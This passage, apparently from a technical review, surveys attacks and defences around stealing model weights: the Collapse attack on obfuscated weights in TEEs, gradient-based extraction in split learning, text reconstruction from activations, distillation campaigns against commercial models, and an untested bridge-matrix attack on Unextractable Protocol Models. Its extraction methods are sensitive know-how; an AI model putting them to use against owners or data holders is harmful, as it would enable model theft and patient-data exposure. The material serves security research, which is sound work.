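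Wang and colleagues had also argued that recovering the weights was computationally hard. They rewrote the task in the form of "learning with errors", a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography and that researchers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues object that this reduction goes in the wrong direction, since many easy problems can be written in the form of a hard one. A proof that ArrowCloak is hard to break would have to show that anyone who could break it could also solve learning with errors. They also found that the rounding step in the argument leaves an extra factor in the equation, and that the numbers do not follow the distributions that learning with errors requires.

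An obvious repair is to use many secret columns instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose noise can lie in 768 directions:

| Secret columns | Columns matched | Copy agrees with owner's model | TEE's work, compared with doing every multiplication itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
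| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The copy gets worse because the attacker loses the private changes along more directions. But the task has only two possible answers, so agreement falls to chance only at 512 secret columns. At that setting, the TEE does as much arithmetic correcting the noise as it would have done without the graphics processor. The estimates at lower settings may also overstate the protection, because the attackers did not train the copies afterwards, as a client with its own records could.

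### One formula for seven disguises

Combining more of these disguises does not produce a fundamentally new one. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. A sparse mask is still sparse after someone scales and shuffles it, and low-rank noise still has low rank. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used this to show that any practical combination of the four disguises fits one formula:

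$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

$S$ is a sparse mask, $L$ is low-rank noise, $D$ scales the columns and $\Pi$ shuffles them. Seven published schemes are special cases. Six use only one of these four disguises, while the seventh, ArrowCloak, uses noise, scaling and shuffling.

The last layer of Yang and colleagues' one-hidden-layer network also fits. Its scalings multiply the columns, and its noise adds the same secret column to each, so the noise has rank one. If $\gamma$ has a single value, the clients already know the direction of that column, because the server sends them $a$.

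An attack on the general formula would work on all seven schemes. Zhou and colleagues built one, called Collapse, for an attacker who has seen several disguised versions of the same weights. Owners often change the secret numbers so that an attacker can't slowly work them out, but each change gives the attacker another disguised version.

Collapse first works out which columns in two versions correspond. It takes a group of columns from each version and counts how many independent directions the two groups span together. Suppose each group has 32 columns, and each version's noise is built from two secret columns. If both groups come from the same 32 original columns, they span 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 directions. If one column differs, they span 37. By swapping columns and watching the count, the attacker can match the two versions without a public model.

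With four versions lined up, the attacker can find the noise directions because they recur in different groups of columns, while the true weights do not. Removing the noise from one pair of versions deletes part of the weights, but the other pair has different noise and supplies the missing part. This avoids the loss that occurs in Liu and colleagues' attack with a single version. Collapse then matches the cleaned columns with the public base model by direction, substitutes public values for any weights that the sparse mask appears to have altered, and fine-tunes the result on at most 1% of the task's training data.

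Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on ViT-Base, BERT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over ten combinations of model and task. The middle column is for a copy that starts from the disguised weights with the disguise still in place.

| Disguise | Disguised weights as they are | After Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask (NNSplitter) | 39.6 | 90.5 |
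| Low-rank noise (LoRO) | 41.1 | 90.6 |
| Scaling (TSQP) | 40.5 | 90.5 |
| Permutation (TransLinkGuard) | 41.0 | 90.6 |
| Noise, scaling and permutation (ArrowCloak) | 41.0 | 90.3 |
| All four together | 39.7 | 90.0 |

The thief would have reached 91.1% with undisguised weights, and 62.5% by fine-tuning the public base model on the same data. The disguised weights contained almost everything the owner wanted to hide, even though a thief who started from them as they were would have done worse than with the public model. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are far too large for that to matter.

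All of these disguises would count as excellent protection if judged by the performance gap. Masking and rounding do destroy information, so the owner's weights may be less fully recoverable from FedLPP's and FedQSN's proxies.

How well LoRO protects a model depends heavily on the attack. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reported that thieves reached 0.94 times the accuracy they would have had with the whole model hidden, compared with at least 3.37 times that accuracy under earlier schemes. But a thief using the Collapse attack got nearly the same accuracy against LoRO as against a model with no protection.

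In federated training, new disguises could help thieves in the same way. If the server disguised the weights differently for each of five hospitals in a round, the hospitals could pool five versions of exactly the same weights. A single hospital that saved versions from different rounds would find this harder, because the training between rounds would distort the count of directions. Yang and colleagues' clients can each estimate the noise from one version, without comparing several.

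### Mixing columns and rows

All seven schemes leave each original column in one piece. Zhou and colleagues propose two new constructions that do not. One replaces each column with a blend of two, for instance twice column 5 minus 0.7 times column 311. They choose the blends so that the TEE can undo them with little work. The other also blends the rows of the matrix, and blends the input in a matching way so that the row changes cancel:

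$$(X M_X)\,(M_X^{-1}\, W\, M_W) = X W M_W$$

Here $X$ is the input and the two matrices $M_X$ and $M_W$ do the blending. The TEE then only has to undo $M_W$.

Combining both constructions with the earlier disguises lowered Collapse's average accuracy to 62.2%, about what a thief would get by fine-tuning the public model. Computing one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, close to ArrowCloak's 923. With the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, however, the attack scored 66.9%, while the public model reached only 51.2%, so the disguised weights may still have been of some use to a thief.

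A more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues designed the new disguise to stop Collapse and tested it only against the unadapted version of that attack. They acknowledge this and claim no general security. ArrowCloak had also withstood the attack it was designed to stop. Blending pairs of columns would probably not be enough alone, because a layer with 768 columns has only about 295,000 pairs, and an attacker with the public model could check which pair best explains each disguised column. Blending the rows makes that search much harder, but nobody has shown by how much.

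A valid proof would be more reassuring than surviving one attack. *Amulet* (2025) describes a provably secure disguise for the entire model that needs only two TEE calls per answer. That would be a considerable advance if it holds up, since Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing schemes are either secure but slowed by frequent TEE calls, or fast but insecure.

### When there is no public base model

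ArrowMatch and its successors need to compare the disguised columns with those of the model the owner started from. Liu and colleagues tested their attack using instead a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained independently. The attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy scored 51.8% on film reviews, about the same as guessing. An owner whose model is private from the start is therefore much safer from these attacks.

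An owner cannot rely on hiding which public model they used, because an attacker can try several candidates and see which gives clear matches. In the same test, the average margin between the best and second-best match for each column was 0.805 with the correct model and 0.009 with the unrelated one. It is less clear how far an owner would have to retrain a public model before the matches disappeared, since all the models in these tests had undergone fairly ordinary fine-tuning.

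Some steps of the attacks don't need a public model. Collapse lines up the versions and removes the low-rank noise using only the disguised weights. The attacker would still not know the scalings or the original order of the columns, which the published attack uses the public model to find.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) shows how to recover the order without a public model. It studies systems like TransLinkGuard, in which the TEE also adds noise to the data it sends to the graphics processor. With fresh noise for every query, a typical exchange would take 187 seconds to produce its first word, compared with 3.6 seconds if the TEE mixes its noise from a small stock prepared in advance. With a stock of ten, all the noise lies in ten directions. An attacker can learn these directions by sending zeros and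 recording what comes back. The attacker can then send a single 1 in each position in turn, filter out the noise and see where the 1 ends up.

In a simulation of such a system, this attack recovered the secret order for one layer of the eight-billion-weight LLaMA-3 in about six minutes, and for one layer of a model with 405 billion weights in about 100 minutes. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 scored 82.34% on school mathematics problems, the same as the original. Increasing the stock of noise only made the attack slower. An ordinary federated client could not use this attack, because it has no TEE to send the test inputs to.

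But a federated client may not need to recover the order or the scalings. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the client can run the disguised network as it is, and needs only its own labelled records to estimate the output noise. A private base model would hide the exact weights from the client, but would not stop it from obtaining a model that works as well as the owner's.

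## Split training and model extraction from gradients

In split learning, the client receives only some of the model's layers, and the owner's server runs the rest. The client's layers are exact, so its gradients are not computed on damaged weights. The other layers never leave the server, even in masked, rounded or disguised form.

In the original version, as Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, describe it, clients take turns, and each passes the layers it has trained to the next. Split federated learning lets them train in parallel and averages their layers, as FedAvg does. Each batch of records goes through four steps:

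1. The client runs the batch through its layers and sends the server the results, called activations, along with the correct labels.
2. The server runs the activations through the hidden layers, computes the loss and adjusts the hidden layers.
3. The server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
4. The client uses this gradient to adjust its own layers.

Split training requires the server to be available for every batch, whereas in FedAvg each client communicates with the server once per round, but the client needs much less computing power in split training. Long and colleagues' volunteer networks also split a model by layers, but the volunteers together hold all the layers.

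### What a gradient reveals

The hidden layers stay on the server, but the gradients the client receives depend on them. Suppose the client's layers produce activations of 1.0 and 0.4, and the only hidden layer multiplies these by 0.5 and 1.0 and adds the results to get 0.9. If the label is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the error is −0.1 and the server returns −0.1 × (0.5, 1.0) = (−0.05, −0.10). A dishonest client can send the same activations again with a label of 0. The error is then 0.9, and the server returns (0.45, 0.90). The difference between the two gradients is (0.5, 1.0), which equals the hidden weights, provided the server has not updated them between the two requests.

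This trick works only for a single linear layer. Li and colleagues explain that with two layers and a ReLU between them, gradients reveal the weights only up to their signs, and finding the signs requires predictions. They therefore tried to build approximate copies.

The attacker takes part as an ordinary client. It has the client-side layers, knows the loss function and the design of the hidden layers, and can request gradients, but the server never returns a prediction. When the server did return predictions, existing attacks copied the hidden layers very well, because the attacker already had the rest of the model.

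All five of their attacks keep the client's layers as a starting point and train a replacement for the hidden ones:

- Craft-ME starts with random noise for each category and uses the server's gradients to alter it until the model's loss for that category is small. It then trains the copy on these artificial images.
- GAN-ME uses the gradients to train a generator, a network that produces such images on demand, and trains the copy on its output.
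- GM-ME takes real images from a related dataset and trains the copy until its gradients match the server's, by minimising $\|\nabla_x \ell_{\text{copy}} - \nabla_x \ell_{\text{original}}\|^2$.
- Train-ME ignores the gradients and trains the copy on the attacker's own share of the training data.
- SoftTrain-ME also uses real training data, but first asks for each image's gradient under every possible label. If a wrong label's gradient resembles the right one's, the copy learns to give that label some probability.

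### Results on a small image classifier

The target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier that scored 91.89% on CIFAR-10. The table shows the copies' percentage accuracy when two, five or eight layers are hidden. In the fine-tuning setting, the target barely changed during the attack, and attackers with real data had 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. In the other setting, ten clients trained the model from scratch, and attackers with real data had 5,000 images. The baseline trained all 11 layers on the same images without using the client's layers.

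| Attack | Fine-tuning, 2 hidden | 5 hidden | 8 hidden | From scratch, 2 hidden | 5 hidden | 8 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.6 | 83.5 | 35.5 | 86.0 | 35.6 | 15.3 |
| GAN-ME | 91.9 | 84.9 | 18.8 | 86.0 | 40.0 | 17.5 |
| GM-ME | 92.0 | 80.3 | 12.5 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Train-ME | 92.1 | 90.8 | 70.3 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 78.6 |
| SoftTrain-ME | 92.0 | 90.5 | 71.3 | 90.3 | 87.0 | 56.8 |
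| Baseline | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

With five hidden layers and a stable target, the best copy was 1.1 points worse than the original, and the two models agreed on 95% of test images. An attacker with no original training data still reached 85%. With eight hidden layers, the attacks without real data failed, and the best copy scored 71.3%.

Train-ME, the most successful attack at five hidden layers, does not use gradients. A copy trained on the attacker's 1,000 images alone scored 49.6%, while one that also used the client's six layers scored 90.8%, so the layers that the owner had handed over were the main leak. A Train-ME run against eight hidden layers took just over five minutes on one consumer graphics card. Keeping the design of the hidden layers secret would hardly have helped, since copies whose hidden part was longer, shorter, wider or thinner than the original's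 all scored at least 90%.

A harder task offers more protection. On CIFAR-100, a copy trained on 1,000 images fell more than 20 points short of the original. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was about 10 points for a different network with only two hidden layers.

Gradients were much less useful against a model still in training, because the server's answers to the same query kept changing. With five hidden layers, the best attack without real data fell from 84.9% to 40.0%. (The paper's text gives about 86% for this case, but its table gives that figure for two hidden layers.) The attackers' artificial images and false labels also lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by two or three points, which might make the owner suspicious.

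*EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) overcame much of this problem. Its attacker starts training the copy at the beginning of the run instead of near the end, so the copy trains on more varied artificial images. The attacker also alternates between ten generators and blends their images. With five hidden layers and no real data, the copy scored 81.3%, compared with 45.5% for GAN-ME and 89.2% for the target.

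The gradients help most when the attacker has little data. EMGAN beat Train-ME by 12 points with 50 real images, but by only 2.5 with 200. A hospital with thousands of suitable records would probably have little use for the gradients, but a specialist clinic might find them useful because its records cover only a few conditions. When each client had images from only two of the ten categories, an EMGAN attacker that used its own images scored 19.5%, while one that used only artificial images scored 65.5%.

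The server can respond by withholding gradients from any client whose loss is far below the average, since the attacker designs its artificial images to have a low loss. This cut the score of the copy made without real data from 81% to 38%. The defense works poorly when honest clients also have few records, because their losses are then similar to the attacker's. It does nothing against Train-ME, which needs no gradients.

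### Weakening the client's layers

If the open layers are the main leak, the owner can try to make them less useful. Li and colleagues tested L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\ell + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The sum covers the client-side weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them towards zero. This limits how much useful information the layers can extract from an image. The table gives results with five hidden layers against a Train-ME attacker with 1,000 images. The last column is the error when a curious server tries to reconstruct clients' images, so higher values are better for the clients.

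| Penalty $\lambda$ | Owner's model | Copy | Gap | Image reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 1.5 | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 3.0 | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 8.6 | 0.0145 |

The copy loses a little over two points for every point the owner's model loses. At the middle setting, the owner's model is already worse than the copy a thief could make of the undefended model. The tradeoff is even worse with four hidden layers, where the owner's model loses 8.5 points under the strongest penalty and the gap is only 2.4 points.

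### Hiding the model exposes the data

Keeping more layers on the server seems to protect the model better, but it can expose the clients' images. Copies of the model were poor when the server kept eight layers. The clients then run only three layers, however, and the activations they send still resemble the original images. A server can train a decoder on its own images and use it to turn the clients' activations back into pictures.

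In the EMGAN experiments, clients count as protected if the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed images is at least 0.025. Meeting this standard on CIFAR-10 took at least six client-side layers, which left five hidden, and a thief could copy those five fairly well. Even six may be too few, because the earlier paper measured an error of only 0.0114 for the same split, although the lightest L1 penalty raised it to 0.0270.

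These measurements assume a passive server. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a dishonest server can send false gradients that train the clients' layers to produce activations it can decode. The server does not need to know anything about those layers, but it does need a public dataset of the same general kind as the clients' records. An owner that can steer the clients' layers in this way does not have to rely on the clients having only a few layers.

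The conflict is sharper in language models. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split the 12-layer GPT-2 and tried to recover 32-token passages from the data that crossed the split. Their attacker had the publicly released version of the client-side layers and 32 public passages to practise on.

| Layers run by the client | Tokens recovered, activations only | With gradients too | Whole passages recovered, activations only | With gradients too |
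|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| 6 | 94.2% | 97.4% | 13.7% | 37.8% |

The server sees both signals, so the columns that include gradients apply to it. Giving clients another quarter of the model protected about one more token in a hundred from the server. Fewer reconstructions were perfect, but a patient's record with one wrong word is still readable. For a small model like this one, an owner would give the hospitals many weights for little gain in privacy.

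### Disguising activations instead of exposing layers

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivPair, a method meant to protect the text without giving clients more of the model. The client runs the first five layers and the last layer of a language model, and the server runs the layers in between. Clients need the last layer because a language model's labels are the next words of the text, so sending labels to the server would reveal the text.

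Keeping the labels at home is not enough, because the server also has a copy of the last layer and can use it to predict the words. PrivPair therefore gives each client two small private networks, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first disguises the activations $s_A$ before the client sends them:

$$s_A' = s_A + h_1(s_A)$$

The server runs these through the middle layers and returns $s_B'$. The second network then tries to recover what the server would have returned without the disguise:

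$$\hat{s}_B = s_B' + h_2(s_B',\; s_A' - s_A)$$

The client trains both networks on public text, $h_1$ to make the server's predictions wrong and $h_2$ to make the client's predictions correct. Ordinary noise cannot do this, because any noise that degrades the predictions from the server's copy of the last layer also degrades those from the client's copy.

Jin and colleagues tested PrivPair on four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The leakage rows show word overlap between the original and reconstructed texts, from 0 to 1, under BiSR, the attack that did best against PrivPair. The other rows show percentage accuracy for the first two tasks and, for counselling, word overlap with a reference answer, out of 100.

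| | Banking requests | General service requests | Counselling dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, no defence | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Leakage, PrivPair | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Score before fine-tuning | 54.3 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Score after, no defence | 70.9 | 83.6 | 39.3 |
| Score after, PrivPair | 66.4 | 79.1 | 39.1 |

PrivPair kept most of the improvement from fine-tuning, but training took 38% longer, mainly because of the initial preparation. A rival defence, adding noise to the activations, left BiSR's leakage almost unchanged and lowered both classification scores below those of the untuned model.

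However, the leakage figures may be too optimistic, because Jin and colleagues used a BiSR decoder trained on undisguised activations and did not retrain it against the disguise. They argue that a server could not retrain it either, because the server has no examples of known text paired with disguised activations. But their preparation step seems to supply such examples. The client runs the same public text with and without the disguise, and both runs need the middle layers, which are on the server. The server could decode the undisguised run and match it to the disguised one. Clients that trust each other can also share their private networks, but then a single client that cooperated with the server would expose the whole group.

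### What split fine-tuning gives the clients

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks in which a server reconstructs clients' text, either from the activations alone or by tampering with the gradients. PrivPair's tests cover the same threat. They do not measure how well a client could copy the owner's model, even though the design gives a client several advantages in doing so.

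PrivPair freezes the middle layers because training them on disguised activations would make them unfit for normal use. Fine-tuning therefore changes only the layers the clients hold. If the owner started from a public base model, a client could assemble the exact finished model, as with FedProxy. All four models in the experiments were public.

Keeping the middle layers secret is much safer, but less safe than in Li and colleagues' setting, where the server returns no predictions. A PrivPair client receives the middle layers' output and has the last layer, so it can compute the model's full predictions for any text. It can also train a substitute for the middle layers by matching their output directly, which an offsite-tuning client can't do. These queries wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because clients have to send public text through the server to prepare their private networks.

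The main obstacle is the amount of data. The middle of Llama-3.1-8B has 26 layers and more than five billion weights. In the single-client experiments, normal training and preparation would have sent at most eight or nine million tokens through it, while Men and colleagues used 50 billion to repair a model that was missing only nine layers. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because each token here yields thousands of numbers instead of a single next word. Still, a thief trying to copy the model's general abilities would probably need far more traffic than normal training produces, so a server could slow this kind of theft by capping each client's traffic. Copying the model's skill at one narrow task might take much less traffic.

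### Copying the finished model through its answers

An owner can withhold predictions during training, but not once it sells the model as a service. Customers can then collect the model's answers and train their own model on them, a form of distillation that requires no access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on Claude's most distinctive abilities, including coding and the use of software tools.

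The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so a simple limit on each account would not have stopped the campaigns. The operators bought access through resellers that mixed their queries with those of unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Owners can make distillation harder by withholding the reasoning a model produces before its answer, because a copy learns more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. But customers may find ways to extract it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with its models to obtain protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published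 a warning about large-scale distillation of American models, which names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development strategy.

These accounts come from the companies that lost the data and from their government, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the resulting models improved. But the scale suggests that the buyers found the answers worth the effort, even without any of the owner's weights.

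Detection seems to help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to the campaigns reported in February would still leave 1.6 million exchanges, about ten times DeepSeek's whole share. A hospital that helped train a model would also not need fraudulent accounts to query it, because it would be an ordinary customer. It would have suitable records of its own and might already have some of the model's layers on its disk.

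## Unextractable Protocol Models: weights that change as they are trained

In split federated learning, the owner's server keeps the hidden layers. When strangers pool their computers to train a model from scratch, the participants together hold all the layers, so no server needs to hold any. Pluralis Research, which organises such training, wants to stop any participant from leaving with the whole model. Long and colleagues at the company presented their method, Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs), at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 and reposted the paper in May 2026.

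Each machine runs one group of consecutive layers, called a stage, and several machines hold copies of each stage so that training can continue when a machine leaves. UPMs protect only the weights. The code and the training data can be public, and the machines running the first stage receive the training text, so the method would not suit hospitals training on private records.

Keeping the weights secret is meant to fund the training. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposed giving participants a share of the model in proportion to the computing they supply, and selling access to the model. Anyone who took the full weights could run the model in a data centre more cheaply than a scattered network can, and participants would then have little reason to contribute. Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* presents this approach as an alternative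 to open models, which depend on rich companies releasing weights for free. Pluralis has a commercial interest in showing that the method works. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $7.6 million from investors, and all the tests below come from its own researchers.

### Collecting the stages one at a time

The main threat is the piecewise Sybil attack, in which one participant keeps rejoining under new names until it has every stage. Suppose an attacker controls a share $p$ of all the machines that want to take part, and the model has $S$ stages with $R$ copies of each. If the protocol assigns places at random in every time step, the attacker gets a particular stage with a probability of about $pR$ per step. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting every stage within $N$ steps as

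$$(pRN)^S$$

With assumed values of $p = 0.01$, $R = 10$ and $S = 8$, the estimate reaches 1 after ten steps. Training and serving a large model can take millions of steps, so without a defence even an attacker with a very small share of the machines would eventually succeed.

### A matrix and its inverse

UPMs keep changing the weights so that stages collected at different times do not fit together. Let $V$ be the last matrix in one stage and $U$ the first matrix in the next:

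$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the numbers reaching $V$ are (1, 1), the first stage sends (2, 1) and the second turns this into (4, 7).

The machine running the first stage now generates a random invertible matrix $T_1$ and sends it to its neighbour. The first machine replaces $V$ with $VT_1$, the second replaces $U$ with $T_1^{-1}U$, and both delete $T_1$. The output stays the same because the two changes cancel:

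$$(VT_1)(T_1^{-1}U) = VU$$

Some time later they do the same with a new matrix, $T_2$, without undoing the first change. Take these two matrices:

$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Rows of $V$ | Rows of $U$ | Sent between stages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 3), (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (4, 7) |
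| After $T_1$ | (1.2, 1.6), (−0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 1), (2, 3) | (0.4, 2.2) | (4, 7) |
| After $T_2$ | (−1.6, 1.2), (−0.6, −0.8) | (−2, −3), (−1, 1) | (−2.2, 0.4) | (4, 7) |

Suppose an attacker copied the first stage at the start and the second stage after $T_2$. The old $V$ outputs (2, 1), but the new $U$ needs (−2.2, 0.4) as input, so the final output is (−5, −5) instead of (4, 7). The attacker was running the second stage when $T_2$ arrived and may have kept $T_2$ instead of deleting it, but undoing $T_2$ gives (0, 5), which is still wrong. Joining the two pieces requires the product $T_1T_2$, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix, and the attacker never saw $T_1$.

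If the attacker had taken the two stages only one step apart, the single matrix it kept would have been enough to make them work together. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they join.

In two dimensions, an attacker could find a missing rotation by trying different angles. But Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models tested, passes 2,048 numbers per token between layers, and a rotation of that size has about 2.1 million independent numbers. Permutation and scaling disguises leave each column's direction recognisable, while these matrices mix all the directions together. A model trained from scratch also has no public base model to compare it with.

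### Making it work in a language model

Two parts of a transformer need extra matrices. Many models normalise the vector entering a layer by dividing it by its root mean square, which depends on the vector's length. A transform that changed the length would therefore change the result. Long and colleagues add a matrix $Q$ that cancels the transforms when the layer computes the length.

A transformer layer also adds its input to its output. The input and output use different transforms, so each layer needs matrices to convert between them. These matrices depend on the transforms at both ends of the stage. Long and colleagues conclude that a stolen stage must match both its neighbours at the same time, which makes a full set of stages harder to collect.

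They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. In the example, (2, 1), (0.4, 2.2) and (−2.2, 0.4) all have length $\sqrt{5}$. Orthogonal matrices are easy to invert, and repeated multiplication by them adds little rounding error. With other kinds of matrix, the error can grow exponentially.

Training also needs a compatible optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual choices, Adam and AdamW, keep a running average of each weight's squared gradient. Squaring removes the signs, so the old average isn't enough to work out the new one after a transform. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have squares of (9, 16), but $T_1$ turns them into (−1.4, 4.8) and (5, 0), whose squares differ. Long and colleagues instead use Muon, a newer optimiser that averages the gradients themselves. With orthogonal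 transforms, Muon takes the same steps as it would in the original model.

### Accuracy and overhead

The transforms do very little harm to the model. With 32-bit weights, 10,000 transforms changed the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B and a Qwen model with half a billion weights by less than 0.01. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, but Long and colleagues solved this by transforming a high-precision copy on disk and loading a rounded version for each new step. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days, so a model in long-term use would undergo far more.

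At that rate, the transforms added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to graphics memory. Each transform took 0.05 seconds, which would add 0.2% to response time, so the 3% presumably covers one transform for each of the model's 16 layers.

The training experiments used three sizes of GPT-2 and 1.9 billion tokens of web text. With orthogonal transforms, the final loss was within 0.01 of that from ordinary training at every size. Applying a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. Other transforms could raise the loss substantially. One setting, which stretched some directions by up to about a tenth and shrank others by as much, raised the final loss of GPT2-XL from 3.16 to 4.48.

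Long and colleagues ran all these experiments on single machines. They did not test real internet connections or side-channel attacks that infer secrets from timing or shared memory. The results show convincingly that the mathematics works, but the overheads could differ in a real network.

### The chance of collecting a matching set

With the transforms in place, Long and colleagues assume that the attacker needs all the stages within three consecutive steps, because it can convert the first and third to match the second. There are $N - 2$ such windows in $N$ steps, so the estimate becomes

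$$(N-2)(3pR)^S$$

Both estimates simplify more exact formulas in the paper's appendix, and they are too high when the probabilities are not small. Here are both versions for eight stages with ten copies each:

| Attacker's share, $p$ | Transforms | Steps | Estimate | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no | 10 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | yes | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00017 |
| 0.01 | yes | 15,000 | about 1 | 0.27 |
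| 0.001 | yes | 15,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |

At one transform every 30 seconds, 15,000 steps take about five days. An attacker with 1% of the machines would have roughly a one-in-four chance of collecting a matching set in that time, and an attacker with 0.1% would have almost no chance.

Long and colleagues advise keeping $3pR$ below about 0.2, but it is 0.3 in the 1% case. Even at 0.2, the estimate for eight stages reaches 1 after about 390,000 steps, or 136 days, and a commercial model might be in service for longer than that. Dividing the model into more stages would help, since each extra stage would divide the estimate by five.

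The formulas assume that the protocol assigns machines new places in every step, but Long and colleagues recommend that machines keep their stage and that newcomers queue. This would slow down an attacker who depends on rejoining, but it would help one who has eight machines under eight names. That attacker could keep each machine that received a new stage, withdraw the duplicates and have them rejoin. With random placement, this would take about 22 placements on average. The attacker would then hold all eight stages at the same time, and they would fit together without bridge matrices.

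Long and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an attacker has far fewer machines than the protocol has places, which is 80 in this example. However, eight machines, a tenth of that number, are enough. They point out that a machine that leaves and rejoins might get its old place back, or lose its place to someone else in the queue. Either would slow the attacker. Collusion would be simpler, since eight participants who held different stages could pool them at an agreed moment.

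### Comparing two copies of the same stage

The calculation for transformers also overlooks a way to recover bridge matrices. In the example, suppose the attacker saved the second stage's matrix at the start, $U_0$, and again after $T_2$, when it was $U_2 = (T_1T_2)^{-1}U_0$. The attacker can then compute

$$U_0\,U_2^{-1} = T_1T_2$$

which is the missing bridge. In a model that has finished training, only the transforms change the weights, so the comparison should give the exact answer. During training the weights also learn, but the normalisation matrix $Q$ does not, so comparing two copies of $Q$ would still work.

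An attacker who did this would not need all eight stages within three steps. It could hold stages 1 and 2 together on Monday, and stages 2 and 3 together on Tuesday. Its two copies of stage 2 would let it convert Monday's stage 1 into Tuesday's form, and it could repeat this along the chain.

Long and colleagues give a formula for collecting stages in neighbouring pairs, but they apply it only to simpler networks without the matrices that depend on both ends. For an attacker with 0.1% of the machines, the exact version gives a 55% chance of success after one day, whereas the formula they use for transformers gives about two in a billion. Neither figure is a realistic forecast, because both assume new places in every step. This attack follows from the published equations, but Long and colleagues neither discuss nor test it.

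### The cost of repairing a stitched model

An attacker whose stages do not match could join them anyway and retrain the result. Long and colleagues measure how well a model resists this with their excludability ratio, which is the attacker's computing power divided by that used to train the original model. The name comes from economics, where a good is excludable if its seller can keep it from people who don't pay. Long and colleagues think a ratio above 0.1 would put most large models out of an attacker's reach. Long's 2024 paper set a much stricter standard of a ratio above 1, meaning that extraction had to take more computing power than training from scratch.

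"Unextractable Protocol Models" tested the attack on Llama 3.2 1B, using both Meta's released weights and a version trained for the paper. When every layer's weights came from a different time, the stitched model's perplexity rose above 60,000, about the same as for random weights. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a new model to the same level, and for a perplexity of 17 the figure was about 80%.

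This is strong evidence that the defense works against an attacker who simply joins the pieces and trains everything, but the ratio is supposed to describe the best possible attack. The attacker knows that the stitched model fails because it lacks one bridge matrix at each join. For this model, the bridges for 15 joins would contain about 63 million numbers, around 5% of the total. The attacker could freeze the stolen weights and train only the bridges. Long and colleagues do not report trying this, so the true ratio could be well below 0.6. A model with eight stages would have only seven joins to repair.

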